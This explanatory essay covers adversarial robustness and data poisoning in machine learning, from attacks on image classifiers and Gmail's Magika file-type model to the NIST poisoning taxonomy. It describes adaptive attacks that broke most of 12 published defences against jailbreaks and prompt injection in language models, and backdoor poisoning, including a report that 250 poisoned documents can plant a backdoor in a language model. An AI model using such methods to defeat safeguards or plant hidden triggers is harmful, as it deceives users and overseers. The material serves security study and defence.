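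A third is a feedback loop, in which a model's output affects its later input. The company's spam filter could develop one even if no spammer attacks it. If it wrongly hides a supplier's messages and employees never look in the spam folder, nobody reports the error, so the weekend retraining can't correct it.

Tests for this kind of robustness use typical conditions rather than the worst ones. ImageNet-C contains pictures with 19 kinds of common damage, including blur and the effects of bad weather. A model's score is its average performance on them, with no attacker choosing the most harmful damage for each picture. Muthukumar and colleagues note that models trained on such damage can become too specialised in the kinds seen in training.

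Success against random changes is weak evidence of success against chosen ones. In the smoothing example, the classifier gave the same label nine times out of ten under noise that would typically move a full-size ImageNet picture an ℓ2 distance of about 194. That result guaranteed resistance only to chosen changes of up to 0.64, about 300 times smaller. Olivier and Raj also cite research that found little correlation between robustness to most random changes and robustness to the worst change.

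Official documents use "robustness" in different ways. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no glossary entry for "adversarial robustness", but its summary uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy. The EU's AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "high-risk" AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions robustness and feedback loops. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and model poisoning. Under the Act, a model's robust accuracy on attacked pictures is therefore evidence about its cybersecurity.

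Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't keep to this division. Recital 27, part of its non-binding introduction, counts resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of "technical robustness". They trace this to ethics guidelines from 2019, which treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved resistance to attack under cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act, but the recital kept the older usage. Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, also blurs the division by defining cybersecurity to cover accidents as well as attacks.

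Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. The National Law Review reports that this regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 sets no minimum score for robustness. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

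### Reasons to measure it without an attacker

One reason Carlini and colleagues give for studying adversarial robustness, apart from security, is to test for rare failures. Suppose a self-driving car's vision system fails in one situation in a billion. A test on a million random situations has less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it quickly. If a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance won't produce a failure either, at least within the range of conditions searched.

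A failure in such a test is harder to interpret, because the search may have found a pattern of pixel changes that the car's camera would never produce. For this purpose, a useful perturbation set would include fog, glare and dirt on the lens, even though these can change pixel values by far more than 8/255.

The other reason is to compare models with human perception. Image classifiers can match or exceed people's accuracy on ordinary pictures, yet changes that people barely notice can reduce a model's accuracy to the level of random guessing. This suggests that models and people recognise objects in different ways. One explanation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention, is that models rely partly on patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't perceive. Small pixel changes suit this comparison because the aim is to find pictures that look the same to a person but that the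 model classifies differently. However, Carlini and colleagues note that people also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have only a short time to look.

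## Adversarial robustness in security: attackers who know the defence and choose the cheapest route

Security engineers also want systems to keep working under attack, but they usually estimate the resources a particular attacker would need to defeat the whole system rather than measure robust accuracy. Security engineers and machine learning researchers agree that a defence must still work against an attacker who knows how it works.

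In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, needs to stay hidden. Designs tend to leak because many people have to know them and enemies can capture the equipment. A spam filter that worked only while spammers didn't know its rules would have the same weakness, since one former employee could reveal them.

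Machine-learning researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle through adaptive attacks, which testers design after studying the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this standard to Kerckhoffs and adds that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours doesn't offer the security of a good cipher, which would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver.

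The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a trained model has no obvious key. White-box tests usually give the attacker all of the model's parameters, but researchers disagree about what else the attacker should get. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) quote one paper whose "white-box" attacker has the training data and another whose attacker does not. Two papers can therefore both report white-box robustness after testing against attackers with different knowledge.

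### Defences that failed once someone studied them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine papers reported robustness to white-box attacks, but none offered a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attack program follows the gradient to find an input that the model gets wrong, so a defence can stop the program by making the gradient missing, random or too extreme to use. The inputs that the model gets wrong still exist, and a program that searches for them in another way can still find them.

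Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and stayed within the limits its developers had set. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Under attack, robust accuracy was between 0 and 9 percent for the six and 55 percent for the seventh. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some developers had combined with them. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47 percent on CIFAR-10, close to the 46 percent its developers had reported.

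Readers can often spot this problem in a paper's own results. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, and regard it as a sign that the test was incomplete.

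Expert reviewers can miss such signs. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main security conferences, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that processes each input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 percent at the usual limit of 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that they also reported about 93 percent accuracy at a limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. On recordings of spoken commands, the model was 83.6 percent accurate without an attack and 95.7 percent under one.

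Carlini traced these results to an error in the test code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0 percent. The developers released three more versions, and Carlini reported breaking each with a similarly small change. The evidence against the second version is the weakest, because Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for that test and the developers replied that their fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10 images. They supplied their own model with the third version, and its robust accuracy also fell to 0 percent. The fourth version's fell to 4 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten categories.

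The dispute was partly about the word "adaptive". The Sabre paper described the defence as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. According to Carlini, its developers meant that AutoAttack had done no better than PGD, and they said Sabre was only meant to resist the attacks in their paper. But AutoAttack is a fixed package of attacks that nobody designed with Sabre in mind. Carlini's paper gives one side's account of private correspondence, although other researchers can rerun the published code.

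The problem has continued into 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* compares about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detectors and recommends a small, simple network with no added defence. At the largest limit, fewer than 30 percent of attacks on this network succeeded, compared with more than half on larger networks with adversarial training. The paper attributes part of this advantage to gradient masking, the broader phenomenon that includes obfuscated gradients. By Athalye and colleagues' standard, that is a reason to doubt the result, because the three standard attacks in the experiments may have missed bad inputs that an adaptive attack would find.

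### The same problem in language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published tests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers commonly test such defences with a fixed list of known malicious prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs on a small computing budget. Neither kind of test is adaptive, and a defence can pass a fixed-list test by learning to recognise old attacks.

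For each defence, the researchers chose the methods that looked most promising from four families. They could use gradients, train a language model to write better attacks, or run a search that repeatedly varied earlier attempts. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Two of the defences use extra markers or a repeated instruction to keep a model on its user's task. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time. The automated search succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time, and contest participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a scoring flaw.

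Human attackers matter more in tests of language models than in tests of image classifiers. In most of computer security, people devise the best attacks and software only assists. Image classifiers were an exception, because simple programs that used gradients broke their defences far more effectively than any person could. Researchers then tried similar programs on language models, but gradients are an unreliable guide to changing words, and expert humans still routinely do better than automated attacks. Testing a defence only with automated attacks therefore leaves out the strongest attacks available.

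The success rates against the 12 defences are not comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differed. The rates also don't show how much work a criminal would have to do. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A company deciding what to protect also needs to know whether attackers would think the effort worthwhile.

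### What the attacker is free to submit

Athalye and colleagues accepted each defence's limits on how much an attacker could alter a picture. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether such limits describe real attackers. They distinguished five levels of freedom an attacker might have, depending on whether the attacker must start from a given input and what the finished input must still do.

| Freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
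|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that contains the required content | Spam with an advertisement, or malware that still runs |
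| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product that faced the threat described in the first row. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had used rules closer to that row than to any other. Under those rules, the attacker received a randomly chosen picture and could change its pixels only slightly.

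An invisible change is useful only if somebody is looking at the input and would object to a visible one. The people watching the pirated boxing match want the stream to continue, so they tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. Nobody inspects the bytes of a malware file for changes. The guards in the third row do look, but they have never seen the attacker without the disguise, so the disguise only has to look like some real face. A subtle change can still help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but if it fails, the attacker can usually try an obvious one.

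Researchers often justify studying small changes to images with the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, cover it with a bag or put a picture of another sign on top. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so designers have to make the car safe when a sign is missing. A classifier that resists small changes but misses unaltered signs more often could make the car less safe.

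Robustness to small changes may also disappear under large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence by Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break the defence within its stated limit. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed any change to the background around a digit, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0 percent, although a person could still read every digit. Even a randomly placed line typically fooled the model within about six tries. The defence was not designed for such changes, so the experiment does not contradict the original result, but it shows that the result is little guide to how the defence would perform against an attacker in the second row of the table.

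### What attackers did in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues, who work in academia and industry, looked for evidence of the methods real attackers use. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords and other private information.

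In July 2022 this detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues picked 100 of the others and tried to work out what had made the detector uncertain about each. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that the most common features were an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages had more than one. Attackers have used such tricks for decades.

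This is good evidence that simple changes can confuse a modern detector, but weaker evidence that attackers never use gradients. Only the people who made the pages know whether a blurry logo was a deliberate trick or careless copying. The researchers would also have missed any gradient attack that made the detector confident a page was legitimate, because that page would not have been in the uncertain group. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

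A phishing page also has to fool its human victim. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 Americans to judge screenshots of real and fake pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers had altered some of the evasive pages themselves, in four ways. Three of these left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing, but people noticed added typos much more often. They tended to overlook a new background image, even though it changes far more pixels, so the number of altered pixels is a poor guide to what makes people suspicious.

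The study also included evasive pages made by criminals, from the set collected by Apruzzese and colleagues. Participants spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so a trick that gets past the detector may lose the attacker some victims. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, and people busy with something else would probably miss more phishing pages.

Real attackers usually face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on huge numbers of attempts, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message or whether a model was involved. A laboratory attack that needs the model's score after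 every attempt would not work against this system.

### Queries, time and skill

When researchers do measure the effort an attack takes, they usually count queries, the inputs the attacker sends to the model. A 2021 contest shows how much this count leaves out. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), participants had to alter 10 phishing pages without changing how they looked, and get each one past 7 detectors. The maximum score was 70, and the number of queries decided ties.

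| Final rank | Score | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

The participant who sent the most queries came last. The organisers' own testers had needed about 5,000 queries for a full score, even with some knowledge of how the detectors worked. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of the top four teams, the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than on attack algorithms. The third-placed team might have had the better attack if time matters more than queries, as it would to a criminal whose pages are soon blocked.

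The contest is weaker evidence about which methods criminals would choose. Its rules rewarded using few queries, and CUJO AI says the winners avoided standard attack methods for that reason. A criminal with thousands of cheap accounts might choose differently.

Researchers seldom examine these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, has argued that the expensive part for a criminal business is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common feature for defenders to recognise, rather than calculating an adversarial example.

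### When gradients are the cheapest route

Gradient attacks can still be worthwhile, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues showed with Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Running every advanced malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail uses a model called Magika to help identify each file's type. A PDF, for example, then goes to the scanner for PDFs. An attacker who fools Magika can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner and avoid having to fool the right one, which is much harder.

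Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail had the same parameters, so anyone could mount a white-box attack, which is unrealistic against most commercial systems. The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to alter while keeping the file working. In tests on seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90 percent of the time.

Here the small number of bytes measures how vulnerable the model was. A criminal wouldn't have to stay within that number, because a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful if it still runs.

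The team also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of its own accounts. This test is less conclusive than the experiments on Magika because it was a single demonstration with a file that popular antivirus programs already missed, and because the researchers had to get around other checks on file types. Because of those workarounds, the PDF opened normally on one operating system, but on others the victim might have had to help open it. The study shows that a gradient attack on one component could weaken a large commercial system, but not that criminals had used such an attack.

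Keeping a model's parameters secret gives less protection than keeping a cipher's key secret. A model that resembles the target can be very useful to an attacker, even though a nearly correct key is useless against a good cipher. When the researchers trained another copy of Magika and prepared attacks on that copy, changes of 10 bytes fooled the original 35 percent of the time. Attacks prepared on several copies worked better.

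### When a robust model is worth its extra errors

Robust training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence adds *a* percentage points to the error rate on ordinary inputs and removes *b* points from the error rate on attacked ones. If attacks make up a share *q* of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors only if

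q · b > (1 − q) · a, which means q > a / (a + b).

For a hypothetical defence with *a* = 8 and *b* = 45, the break-even point is 8/53, or about 15 percent. If 5 percent of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the defence prevents 225 errors on the 500 attacked inputs and causes 760 on the other 9,500. In the averages Bunzel reported for CIFAR-10, robust training lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 7.9 points and gave 53.4 percent accuracy under attack. If the normal model would have got every attacked picture wrong, the break-even point is about 13 percent.

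Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derive a special case of this rule. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model is equally accurate on attacked and unattacked inputs. If the normal model has accuracy *A* and robust training lowers accuracy by *z* points, then *b* = *A* − *z*, and the break-even share is *z*/*A*. A company with a 95 percent accurate model and attacks on 1 percent of its inputs should accept a robust version only if it is at least 94.05 percent accurate. Real robust models are much less accurate under attack than Raff and colleagues assume, so they would need even higher accuracy on unattacked inputs.

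The rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does *r* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes *a*/(*a* + *rb*). Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves loans. An ordinary borrower may repay, or a court may recover the money, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad. If the loss to a criminal is 100 times as large, the break-even share for the hypothetical defence falls from 15 percent to about 0.18 percent. For a spam filter, errors on ordinary messages can do more harm. If hiding a customer's order does ten times as much harm as letting an advertisement through, the share rises to 64 percent.

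The rule also leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as normal training, and a company that regularly retrains its model needs that extra computation each time.

The value of *b* also depends on how people attack. A defence may lower the error rate by 45 points under small pixel changes but not at all under larger ones. If 40 percent of a company's mail is spam but hardly any spammer uses the kind of change the defence resists, the relevant share of attacks is close to zero. An adaptive attack can also reduce *b* to almost nothing, as Carlini's attack on Sabre did.

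The share of attacks can also change after a company chooses a defence. If the defence works, attackers may move to another part of the system. They may also give up, and the company may then see few attacks and conclude that it never needed the defence. If the company leaves its model undefended and one criminal succeeds, others may follow. The rule is therefore more useful for testing whether a proposal is plausible than for making a final decision.

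Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker can exploit a model's ordinary errors by submitting normal inputs until the model gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack, and a defence that adds ordinary errors makes it easier. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed in a separate passage of the paper, arguing that the total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. A rare error that works every time may be more useful to an attacker than many scattered ones. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one such comparison from 2018, a robust image model was worthwhile only if a particular kind of attack occurred at least 7.1 percent of the time.

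### Managing the risk outside the model

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should make their models as accurate as possible and manage attacks by other means. They would use robust models only where an attack is realistic, would do serious harm and has no cheaper remedy. A fraud detector that criminals can test with their own transactions is a better candidate than an internal model that no customer can reach. Few companies have the staff to make models robust. In an earlier survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 of 28 were ready to assign people to this work.

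Many of the alternatives are ordinary security measures. One is to limit which files an email assistant can open. Another is to ban a social media user after one attempt to upload forbidden material, which rules out attacks that need hundreds of tries. Companies also often use statistical malware detectors while assuming that a determined attacker can fool them. Gilmer and colleagues note that such a detector can still catch known malware from unskilled attackers, or help send suspicious files to the right experts.

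A defence inside the model can also be useful without stopping every attacker. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that other researchers designed to resist deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using widely. The filter made this evasion less effective, though it did not stop every other kind. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Relying on such defences conflicts with a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, but it is reasonable if the defender expects the secret to come out eventually and can replace the defence when it does.

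The best argument against relying on the field evidence is that it describes past attackers. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Criminals who now avoid gradient-based attacks because they take too much effort might use them if easier methods stopped working or somebody sold a convenient tool. Raff and colleagues themselves say that these attacks are dangerous largely because attackers could automate the search for weaknesses. A company may also be unable to retrain a model or redesign a product quickly once an attack begins.

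A worst-case test can find such weaknesses in advance, but only among the changes it allows. A severe failure in the test doesn't show that anyone will exploit it, so the company still has to estimate what the attack would cost the attacker and what they would gain.

Google's repair of Magika combined the two approaches. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues used a white-box attack to find a weakness that no criminal was known to have exploited. They then judged possible repairs by whether Magika would still be the easiest part of the system to attack, and did not try to eliminate adversarial examples. They report that even an attacker with substantial resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time against the version Google put into Gmail.

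## Data poisoning: what counts as poisoning and how it works

Data poisoning changes a model by changing the data it learns from, whereas an evasion attack changes the inputs and leaves the model as it is. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. But security engineers were already using the word "poisoning" for attacks on systems that don't learn, and many of them still use it in that wider sense when they write about AI.

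### False entries in a store

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other on the internet. A lookup can involve several servers, so companies use a resolver, a program that keeps recent answers in a cache. In DNS cache poisoning, an attacker gets the resolver to accept a forged answer. If that answer gives the attacker's address for a bank's website, every employee who types the bank's name will reach the attacker's computer until the entry expires, even though the attacker hasn't touched the employees' computers or the bank's.

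The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) does a similar job inside an office network. Each computer keeps a table that matches network addresses to hardware, and it updates the table from announcements without checking who sent them. An intruder who controls one of these computers can therefore claim the address of the internet gateway and receive traffic meant for it.

In both attacks, someone writes a false entry to a store that a trusted component later reads. A security engineer mainly wants to know who was able to write it. A DNS extension, for example, lets a resolver check an answer's digital signature, so outsiders can't supply forged answers. Deleting the false entry makes the resolver work as before, because the entry never changed how the resolver works.

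Training on poisoned data changes the learning system itself. Suppose a spammer gets 50 false reports into the mail filter's weekend retraining. Each one shifts the filter's parameters slightly, as do thousands of honest reports, so no part of the finished filter corresponds to the 50 false ones. Deleting them on Monday doesn't change the filter, and the company has to retrain it without them. Machine-learning researchers therefore concentrate on how poisoned data affects the trained model. They often assume that the attacker can write some share of the data, and don't ask how.

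### The first attacks on learning systems

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was Polygraph, a research system for recognising worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic and turned the features its samples shared into a signature for blocking the worm. Perdisci and colleagues generated traffic that looked suspicious but shared fake features, which caused the algorithm to put the wrong features in the signature. Polygraph had to learn from hostile traffic, so its operators couldn't solve the problem by keeping attackers' data out.

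In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. An attacker with access to 1 percent of its training messages could make the filter useless by sending spam that contained long lists of words from legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and began to hide legitimate mail.

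A simplified filter shows why so few messages can do so much damage. Suppose it has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and scores each word by comparing how often it appears in the two groups. "Invoice" appears in 0.1 percent of the spam and 5 percent of the legitimate messages, so its spam score is 0.1/(0.1 + 5), or about 2 percent. "Gasket" appears in 2 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is zero. If an attacker adds 20 spam messages that contain both words, the score for "invoice" rises to 29 percent, which still indicates legitimate mail, but the score for "gasket" rises to 91 percent. Common words appear in many legitimate messages, which keeps their scores low, but most business letters also contain a few rare words, such as names and product codes, and 20 spam messages are enough to outweigh the few legitimate messages that contain those.

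This attack works even if every label is correct. The attack messages are spam, and employees are right to report them, so a company would not detect the attack by checking its training data for false labels.

The idea is older than the date in the NIST taxonomy. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In two tests, the filter's precision fell: a larger share of the messages it marked as spam were legitimate. The article calls this a type II attack. Its type I attacks try to get spam delivered, and researchers today would call them evasion if the spammer only changes messages sent to a filter that is already trained. People who worked on spam were thus already using "poisoning" loosely.

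Machine-learning researchers sometimes start the history later. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, say that researchers first studied data poisoning in support vector machines, a kind of classifier popular before deep learning. But *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, the best-known paper on the subject, credits earlier work on systems that detect unusual behaviour.

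### Contaminated samples

Statisticians had studied a simpler version of the problem for decades. In 1964 Peter Huber described a contaminated sample as a mixture in which a share ε of the values comes from anywhere and the rest, 1 − ε, comes from the population of interest. He wanted estimates that the bad values couldn't pull far from the truth.

In a sample with 99 values of 10 and one of 1,000, the mean is (990 + 1,000)/100 = 19.9, almost twice as large as 99 of the 100 values. The median, the middle value when the values are sorted, is still 10. If the bad value were a million, the mean would be 10,009.9 and the median would still be 10. Statisticians use the term "breakdown point" for the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean, however large the sample, but for the median it takes at least half the values.

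An attacker who controls a minority of the values can shift the median, but only within the range of the honest values. For example, the median of the whole numbers from 1 to 99 is 50, and adding ten values of 1,000 raises it to 55.

This affects detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm about anything far from it. Such a detector needs a measure of spread to judge what is far. In the sample of 99 tens and one 1,000, the standard deviation, which is based on squared distances from the mean, is 98.5. If the detector uses the standard deviation, an attacker who can add a few extreme values during training can make very strange traffic look normal later. The median distance from the median is 0 in the same sample. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Rubinstein and colleagues used a measure of this second type to protect a detector for large networks.

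Huber's mixture covers both accidents and attacks, since a mistyped 1,000 moves the mean as far as a malicious one. But an attacker who knows how the estimate works can choose the most damaging value, which a typing error will rarely produce.

### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

A model has far more parameters than a mean, and the most damaging training data is much harder to find. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, state the attacker's task in a form that amounts to

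max over D′ in T(D) of J(θ′), where θ′ = M(D′).

D is the clean training data and D′ is the poisoned version. T(D) contains every version the attacker can produce. M is the training procedure, θ′ is the parameters it produces from the poisoned data, and J measures the attacker's success, for example by counting the test messages the filter gets wrong.

The second level is inside M. Training is itself a search for the parameters with the lowest loss on the data, so

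M(D′) = the θ that minimises L(θ, D′),

at least approximately. The attacker maximises on the outside, and the developer unknowingly minimises on the inside. In adversarial training the two are the other way round, because there the developer chooses parameters first and the attacker responds to them. A poisoner moves first and relies on the developer to train the model as usual.

The sample of tens is a small case of the same problem. Let D be 100 values of 10, and let the attacker replace one of them with any number from 0 to 1,000. Training here means finding the number with the smallest total squared distance from the data, which is the mean. Let J be the distance of the result from 10. The attacker maximises J by choosing 1,000, which makes J 9.9. If the developer changes the loss function to the total distance, without squaring, the result is the median, and J is zero whatever the attacker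 does.

Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two versions of T(D). In the first, the attacker can alter up to *n* examples, with fixed limits on how much each example's content and label can change, much like the perturbation sets used for evasion. If the label limit is zero, the attacker can change only the content, and researchers call the attack clean-label. If the content limit is zero, the attacker can only flip labels. In the second version, the attacker can replace up to *n* examples with anything.

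Testing one candidate D′ on a real model means retraining it. An attacker flipping the labels of 10 reports out of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to choose from, so attacks in practice are approximations, and the damage they do is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. Sosnin and colleagues found the exact worst case for small linear models by writing the changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one mathematical problem. Their guarantee holds for a single set of starting parameters and a single order of the training data, so it would not apply if the developer shuffled the data and retrained the model.

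Exact or not, such results usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. The paper on support vector machines assumes the attacker knows the training data. It concedes that this is generally unrealistic, but adds that a real attacker could collect similar data instead and that the assumption gives a worst-case analysis. The formula doesn't explain how the attacker became able to change the data. It represents the security engineer's question about who could write the entry only through the choice of T(D), which a researcher can set to "1 percent of the examples" without identifying anyone who could change them.

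### The four classes in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into four classes. The table applies each to the company's mail filter.

| Class | What the attacker must control | Effect on the model | Effect on the mail filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Some training examples, or their labels | General loss of accuracy | It hides so much ordinary mail that employees stop using it |
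| Targeted poisoning | Some training examples, sometimes with their labels | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs | It hides one supplier's offer and otherwise works normally |
| Backdoor poisoning | Some training examples, and inputs after deployment | Wrong answers whenever a trigger is present | It delivers any message that contains a chosen phrase |
| Model poisoning | The parameters, the updates sent to the model, or the training code | Any of these effects | It behaves as someone at the supplier intended |

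**Availability poisoning** is the least subtle. An attacker with no knowledge of the model can submit examples with wrong labels, though these may need to make up a large share of the data. The damage shows up in ordinary accuracy measurements, and employees who stop receiving orders will complain within a day.

The boundary of availability poisoning is unclear even in the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues include an attack on detectors that watch for intrusions in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors as the plant's normal readings drift, so an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training to make a later attack go unnoticed. This sounds more like targeted poisoning, because the detector may otherwise work normally. OWASP, a non-profit group of security specialists, avoids the problem in its list of risks. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model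 Poisoning* treats all data poisoning as an attack on integrity, because somebody has tampered with the data. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify an attack by what the model does afterwards. Both classifications are valid, so poisoning that makes a filter hide every order can be called an attack on availability or on integrity.

**Targeted poisoning** is easy if the attacker controls labels. A spammer with several employees' accounts could report copies of one supplier's offers as spam until the filter hid them. Researchers have therefore mostly studied the harder clean-label case, where somebody else assigns the labels. Almost all those attacks have been on images, so they are weak evidence about email.

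A related attack targets a whole group of inputs, such as all mail about one trade. Vassilev and colleagues report that it requires little knowledge of the model, and that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the group rather than the whole dataset. An attacker therefore needs few poisoned examples to target a small group of customers, and a filter's overall accuracy would barely change.

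**Backdoor poisoning** dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a category they had chosen. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that category. In ordinary security, a backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system. A backdoor in the mail filter would make it accept messages containing, say, a particular meaningless phrase, rather than let anyone log in. Tests on normal mail wouldn't reveal the backdoor because normal mail doesn't contain the phrase. In experiments on language models, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to create a backdoor.

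Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that need control at both training and test time. Spammers can easily control the test input because they write their own messages and can add the trigger phrase. This is harder for someone who wants to fool a face recognition system, although Wenger and colleagues did it using sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

It is also hard to define how a backdoor differs from a pattern the model learned from data nobody tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. If every genuine order contains "purchase order attached", the filter may learn to treat those words as a sign of legitimate mail, and a spammer can copy them. The meaningless phrase works the same way, except that an attacker put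 it in the training data.

In **model poisoning**, an attacker alters the model directly and needs no false data. Most of the research concerns federated learning, in which many participants each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server. Suppose 500 companies trained the mail filter this way. If the server averaged their updates, one company could multiply its own by 500 and largely determine the result. Servers can discard extreme updates, but a careful attacker will keep each one within a range that looks normal. Backdoors planted this way usually fade unless the attacker keeps taking part.

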